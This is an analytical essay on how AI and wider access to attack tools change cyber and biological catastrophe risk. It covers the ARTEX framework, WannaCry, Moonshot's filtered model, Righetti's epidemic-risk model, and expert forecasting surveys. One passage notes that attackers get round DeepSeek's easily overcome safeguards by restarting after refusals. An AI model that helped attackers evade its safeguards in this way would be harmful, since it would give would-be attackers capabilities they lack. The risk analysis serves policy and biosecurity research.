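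The NSA's case shows how more attackers can cause harm even when no attack succeeds. The threat of attack forces defenders to make more changes, and each change can go wrong. This harm rises with the defenders' workload, which may grow faster or more slowly than the number of attackers.

### Cheap models and resold access

The NCSC says attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with closed models they access through illegal resellers. Developers can close resellers' accounts when they find them, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said the older Chinese model DeepSeek works well enough for many attackers, because its safeguards are easy to overcome and they can start again when it refuses.

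To limit what attackers would gain from its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor (Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot said it wanted to keep the model's general programming skills intact without raising the upper limit of what attackers can do (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026).

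The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor. Repeated tries would weaken the protection further. If the tries were independent, the filtered model would succeed within two tries 96% of the time, and the unfiltered one 99%. In practice a model often fails twice for the same reason, so the filtering may offer more protection than this estimate. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further and may recover some of the lost skill.

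Moonshot announced the model in late October and promised to publish the parameters by 4 November. The surge in Japan had already begun, so the early attacks reflect what weaker open models and resold access could already do. Closed models have since improved. After two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC on 1 December called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, anyone with suitable computers could start running a similar model between April and July 2027.

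### The leaked exploit of 2017

Attack tools had also spread suddenly before AI agents were widely available. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in many versions of Windows. Anyone could now download a tool that few people could have used before. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

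Four weeks after the leak, on 12 May, the malicious program WannaCry used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked people's files and demanded a ransom, and hospitals in England had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya followed on 27 June and permanently destroyed data at companies including the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. The fix had been available for 59 days before the first attack and 105 days before the second.

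Although the leak made the exploit available to everyone, the two most damaging attacks came from states. The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia's military. Ordinary criminals also used the exploit, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but did far less damage. Wider access may have increased the number of attacks, but the worst damage depended on what a few strong actors chose to do. ARTEX has followed a similar pattern so far, with experienced state-aligned groups behind the best-documented attacks.

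### How far the comparison extends to deadlier acts

Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop it from spreading. An English translation appeared on the day the developer removed the original, and by 24 November users had made more than 6,900 copies of it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Any dangerous software could spread in the same way, including a published AI model that gave dangerous biological advice. The case shows that removing a tool can come too late, but not that removal is always useless, because publicity about the withdrawal may have attracted users.

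Willingness to attack is much less likely to carry over from cyberattacks to mass killing. Cyberattacks can make money or gather intelligence at little personal risk, so many people want to carry them out and will use a new tool at once. Few people want to kill large numbers of others. If the 4,200 people who gained a copy of ARTEX had instead gained the ability to start an epidemic, and had tried as often as airline pilots deliberately crash, there would be about one attempt every 700 years. A rapid rise in cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence of how soon a rise in mass killing would follow.

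A cyberattacker can also keep trying after a failure. With a 4.5% chance of success at each target, a group that attacks 200 organisations is almost certain to get into at least one. Someone who could make only one biological attack with the same chance of success would have a 95% chance of failing, and might be arrested before trying again. Repeated attacks also help defenders, because each failed break-in can reveal a weakness while the damage is still small. Defenders can restore data from a backup and send the same repair to millions of computers, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to make and deaths cannot be reversed.

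The most important difference between cyberattacks and biological attacks may be that a cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out nearly every step. A biological attack still requires someone to do laboratory work, and in the largest public trial, AI gave novices no significant advantage in completing it. While this remains true, the number of people able to cause a pandemic should grow much more slowly than the number of people with a copy of ARTEX.

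## Estimates that multiply actors, attempts and success using expert judgement

Estimating the yearly probability of catastrophe from attack records, accident reports and laboratory trials requires putting a number on every factor, using judgement where data is missing, and multiplying the results. Righetti did this in 2025 for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. The model covers only cases in which one to five people, acting without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation, make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

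### The six factors

The table gives the best guess for each factor, with a 90% range in brackets. Specialists are people with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

| Factor | Specialists | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% or 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
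| Operational success | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same |

The head counts start from US degree statistics. About 2,600 Americans a year earn a relevant doctorate. Righetti multiplied this by 16 to count 16 years' worth of graduates whose skills would still be useful, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gave about 87,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

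Laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimated this from the time terrorists had spent preparing past plots and from the judgement of experts and forecasters. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. By this estimate, about half of would-be attackers give up each time their effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year.

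The median forecaster thought a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these figures with the dropout rates gives an average chance of 16% × 0.8% + 8% × 3.5% + 8% × 7%, or about 1%. More than half of the successes come from the 8% who persist for a year. An AI system that helped only these people would not make most would-be attackers more capable. If it instead gave everyone who lasts three months the 7% chance that now takes a year to reach, the average would rise from 1% to 2.2%.

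Experts disagree widely about laboratory success. A 2024 study of 12 experts by Rose and colleagues put it at 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals and 0% to 5% for novices, while the later survey implied 11% for specialists and 1% for graduates. The chosen figure of 20% for specialists lies between the two studies' estimates for skilled people.

Operational success means getting the materials, working undiscovered and carrying out the release. If a plan has four obstacles and people fail at each 30% of the time, as they generally do with unfamiliar, complex tasks, 24% get past all four. Righetti also considered 32 plots against US presidents, of which two injured or killed the target, and 23 elaborate heists, of which 18 succeeded. People who have already managed the laboratory work are probably more capable than average, so Righetti raises their chance of operational success to 50%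 in the text, but the tables use 26% or 33% for non-specialists.

Some of the tables also mislabel this row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", although the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. Anyone who rebuilt the model from the label would get almost the same risk for today, because specialists would become less dangerous and others more dangerous, but would get more than twice the risk with AI.

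The attempt rate is the least certain factor. Historical comparisons with pilots, mass shooters and assassins differed more than a hundredfold, and a survey of experts and forecasters did not narrow the range. Respondents estimated about 1 to 100 attempts a year per million specialists, and 0.01 to 100 per million science graduates. For graduates, that would mean anywhere from one attempt every five years to 2,000 a year. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and gave the historical comparisons more weight.

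Even the chosen rates imply many unrecorded attempts. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, 20 million graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in 30 years, whereas the records contain about two comparable cases. All three groups together would make about 2.6 attempts a year, nearly all of them failures. In this model, AI raises the risk partly by turning such failures into successes, so the forecast is too high if the unrecorded attempts don't exist.

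The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from multiplying three judgements: a 40% chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The exact product is 16%, so rounding it to 20% raises the estimated risk by a quarter. The estimated death toll is based on natural epidemics, for which most of the sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that average to 0.4–1.1 million.

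### From 89,000 capable actors to 981,000

With today's values, the model gives 89,000 capable actors, a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti then supposes that a trial finds AI raising graduates' laboratory success by 10 percentage points over three months, and that judges from the national security field rate attack plans made with AI as satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the number of capable actors rises to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.05% and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. The number of capable actors grows 11-fold and the risk sevenfold, an elasticity of 0.81.

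The scenario raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for specialists and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. It also doubles the attempt rate of the two non-specialist groups, because people who know that AI would help them may be more willing to try. Righetti leaves operational success unchanged, on the assumption that better planning roughly offsets the newcomers' lower ability.

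Multiplying the best guesses shows where the risk comes from. This gives totals of 124,000 actors now and 1.1 million with AI. The published totals differ because they are medians from simulations that draw each factor from its range.

| Group | Capable now | Capable with AI | Share of risk now | Share of risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20,000 | 40,000 | 74% | 21% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 19% | 60% |
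| Everyone else | 52,000 | 520,000 | 6% | 18% |

Risk grows more slowly than the number of actors because the model assumes that newcomers are less likely to try. Specialists make up a sixth of the capable actors today but account for three-quarters of the risk, since each is ten times as likely to make an attempt as a science graduate. Nearly all the people AI would make capable are non-specialists, so if every group kept its present attempt rate, the average rate among capable actors would fall by more than half.

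The larger number of capable actors alone would raise the risk 4.2-fold (4.7-fold if operational success is 33% for non-specialists), and the assumed doubling of their attempt rate accounts for the rest of the sevenfold rise. Righetti gives a reason to expect some increase in the attempt rate but no evidence that it would double. It might more than double, and the next table shows how much the estimate depends on this.

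| Attempt rates with AI | Expected epidemics a year | Rise in risk | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.007 | 4.2-fold | 0.65 |
| Doubled for non-specialists | 0.011 | 7-fold | 0.88 |
| Rising in proportion to laboratory success | 0.053 | 33-fold | 1.6 |

The last row is probably too high, because most people would not consider mass murder however easy it became. But changing one untested assumption moves the elasticity from well below 1 to well above it.

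The scenario may also overstate the effect of a 10-point gain in a trial. It adds the full 10 points to the average for all would-be attackers, although the model estimates that only about a third of them would work for the three months the trial lasts. If only those people benefited, graduates' average success would rise to about 4%. With a similar adjustment for people without science degrees, the risk would rise 3.6-fold. People who persisted beyond three months might gain more than 10 points, which would bring the increase closer to the scenario's estimate. No trial has yet found such an effect, and Hong and colleagues saw no significant gain from the AI models of mid-2025.

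Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million, but pass 100,000 if both rise to those levels. A safeguard that reduces either factor therefore prevents more expected deaths when the other is high.

In a second scenario, AI or another technology also finds more dangerous designs. Expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, even though the number of capable actors stays at 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%. The increase comes mainly from the assumption that each epidemic kills four times as many people.

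### What other forecasters concluded

Eleven people reviewed the model in spring 2025. Six were experts in fields such as biosecurity and terrorism, and five were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They were advised to spend about five hours on the task and could override the model's result at the end. Their combined median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the first AI scenario, while Righetti's estimate rose from 0.15% to 1.05%.

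The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing the author's estimates. They also disagreed with one another, and for several factors one person's 90% range did not overlap with another's. Their uncertainty grew with each step of the calculation, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable actors to a factor of 100 for the yearly chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

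Among the six experts alone, the median number of capable actors rose from 75,000 to 350,000 and the median yearly chance rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which gives an elasticity of 0.71. Their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median can come from a different expert, so the medians need not be consistent with one another. This probably explains why, taken literally, they imply that AI halves the number of deaths in each epidemic.

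In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, without first showing them an author's estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

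Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When the researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The experts' answers therefore implied that the risk was already about 1.5%. But when the same institute surveyed another panel for a follow-up study, the median estimate was 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels had different members, but it suggests that the first panel took the test as a sign of much broader abilities than it measures.

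The first survey's results were more encouraging about safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. If the experts are right, these two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, even though AI had made far more people capable in the laboratory.

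In the follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with the results of the laboratory trial. They surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The true figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, though the groups were too small for the difference between them to be statistically significant.

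This is a reason to distrust expert estimates of laboratory success in particular. In one survey, the median respondent predicted that AI would reach a given level on a written test at least five years later than it did. In the other, the median forecaster far overestimated how much AI could help a novice in the laboratory. A model that relies on the same people for both kinds of judgement can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

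Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had already seen one another's forecasts, so the narrower range may reflect conformity as well as better information.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a future trial found that novices with AI were more successful. These answers come closest to a direct forecast of how risk changes with the number of capable people.

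| Novices who succeed with AI | Median yearly risk of a major outbreak | Rise in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | |
| 25% | 0.7% | 2.3-fold |
| 50% | 1.3% | 4.3-fold |

The elasticity is 0.5 for the first step and 0.6 over the whole range, but the answers lie almost on a straight line. A fixed risk of 0.2%, plus 0.02 percentage points for every 1% of novices who succeed, gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. The forecasters may therefore have thought that each additional capable novice adds the same risk, as in the linear model, and that the rest of the risk comes from other sources. The question included laboratory accidents, for example, which have little to do with what novices can do. If so, the elasticity is low because of these other sources, and each newcomer still adds as much risk as the last.

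The same forecasters expected little change soon. If the trial were repeated, they predicted (at the median) that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Scenarios nobody has listed

Righetti accepts that the estimate, which models one kind of attack, is best seen as a lower limit on the biological risk from AI, since it omits better-resourced groups and other types of weapon. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further in *Dark Speculation* and argue that nobody can give a probability to many of the worst harms from AI, because no analyst has thought of them.

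Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from insurance. A US government programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would repeatedly estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The separation is meant to stop the people who write a frightening scenario from also deciding how likely it is.

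The mathematics comes partly from work on insurance against cyberattacks. Catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size, so the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. In this basic version the rate is constant and does not depend on how many people could cause a catastrophe. Anyone who wanted to add that link would have to supply the number of actors, their attempt rate and their success probability, which are the same uncertain factors as before. If the rate rose tenfold and the size of losses stayed the same, expected losses would rise tenfold.

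### Whether attackers' choices can be an input

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event-tree model that followed attacks with 28 biological agents through 17 stages, with experts estimating how likely terrorists were to take each branch. A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in 2008 and advised the government not to base decisions on it until DHS had corrected the model's faults. The committee argued that the probability of an attacker choosing a course of action should be calculated in the analysis instead of being used as an input.

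The committee's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* gives an example. If scientists discovered that one agent was far more effective than anyone had thought, the model would predict more deaths from it, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The model also assumed a steady rate of attacks. The committee thought this assumption would no longer hold after the first detected attack, whether or not that attack succeeded.

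Some of the arithmetic was also wrong. If a group that has carried out a successful attack has a 90% chance of getting away with each further one, it can expect ten successful attacks in total before someone stops it. The formula in the 2006 assessment gives 1.25, and the contractor's later correction gives 91. DHS also scaled the final results so that the risks from all the agents added up to 1. As a result, the published figures would have stayed the same if a defence had cut every risk to a third, or if the number of attackers had risen tenfold in a way that affected all the agents equally.

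DHS (2008) disputed most of this after reading a draft. It admitted one mathematical mistake but said it had not affected the results. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning, and that specialists in risk analysis disagreed about whether such estimates were legitimate. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm, when even the government, after years of research, could not always predict this. DHS argued that a realistic model would need data on what attackers believe would happen, and that no such data existed.

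The reply is persuasive about how terrorists behave now, but less so about how they would behave after a change in technology. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, spent heavily on biological weapons that didn't work. But an analyst's estimate of how often people try reflects how hard an attack is today, so each new level of difficulty would need a new estimate. Righetti makes a simple adjustment of this kind by doubling the attempt rate. A better one would need evidence on how people with violent aims respond when a method becomes easier, which might come from other weapons whose availability has changed.

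The committee also showed that when experts are unsure of a probability in such a model, only the average of the values they consider possible affects the overall distribution of deaths. Righetti's figures are medians, and the averages are much higher because the uncertainty is so lopsided. If the published ranges follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.35% now and 2.6% with AI, compared with the published medians of 0.15% and 1.05%. Average expected deaths are about four times the published figures in both cases. The proportional rise hardly changes, but anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the averages.

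### How the number of steps can decide the answer

Two people can use the same method of multiplying probabilities and reach opposite conclusions. Righetti cites the dispute over nuclear terrorism between Matthew Bunn of Harvard, who published a mathematical model of the risk in 2006, and the political scientist John Mueller, who replied to such fears in 2009. Using illustrative figures, Bunn calculated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. Mueller listed 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome. A group with a 50% chance of overcoming each one would succeed about once in a million attempts.

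The gap between the two figures is far too large to be explained by their difference in scope, with one covering the whole world for a decade and the other a single attempt. Mueller's result depends heavily on the number of steps and on treating them as independent. A group with a 95% chance at each of 20 independent steps would succeed 36% of the time. Dividing the same plot into more steps, without raising the probability of each, makes it look less likely to succeed. Counting too few steps risks the opposite error, because it can leave out an obstacle. Righetti's model has few steps, which makes it easier to check but also makes its result depend heavily on each guess.

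### Lone attackers, groups and states

Hersman and Nelson complain that lone attackers receive too much attention and groups and states too little. Their criticism could apply to the model's scope, which excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the best-documented group to have tried to make biological weapons, because more than five people worked on the weapons.

Righetti chose lone attackers because AI could change their chances most. The experts consulted by Rose and colleagues gave groups with some relevant skill and money a 40% to 50% chance of success without better AI. Help from AI could at most roughly double that chance, but it could raise a graduate's 1% chance many times over. Starting with lone attackers is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company wants to know how much risk the model would add.

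It is a poor guide to how fast the total risk grows. Suppose groups and states together add a 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic, and AI leaves that unchanged. The total would then triple from 0.45% to 1.35%, instead of rising sevenfold, and the elasticity with respect to lone actors would fall from 0.81 to 0.46. If AI also doubled the danger from groups and states, the total would reach 1.65%, and a quarter of the increase would come from them.
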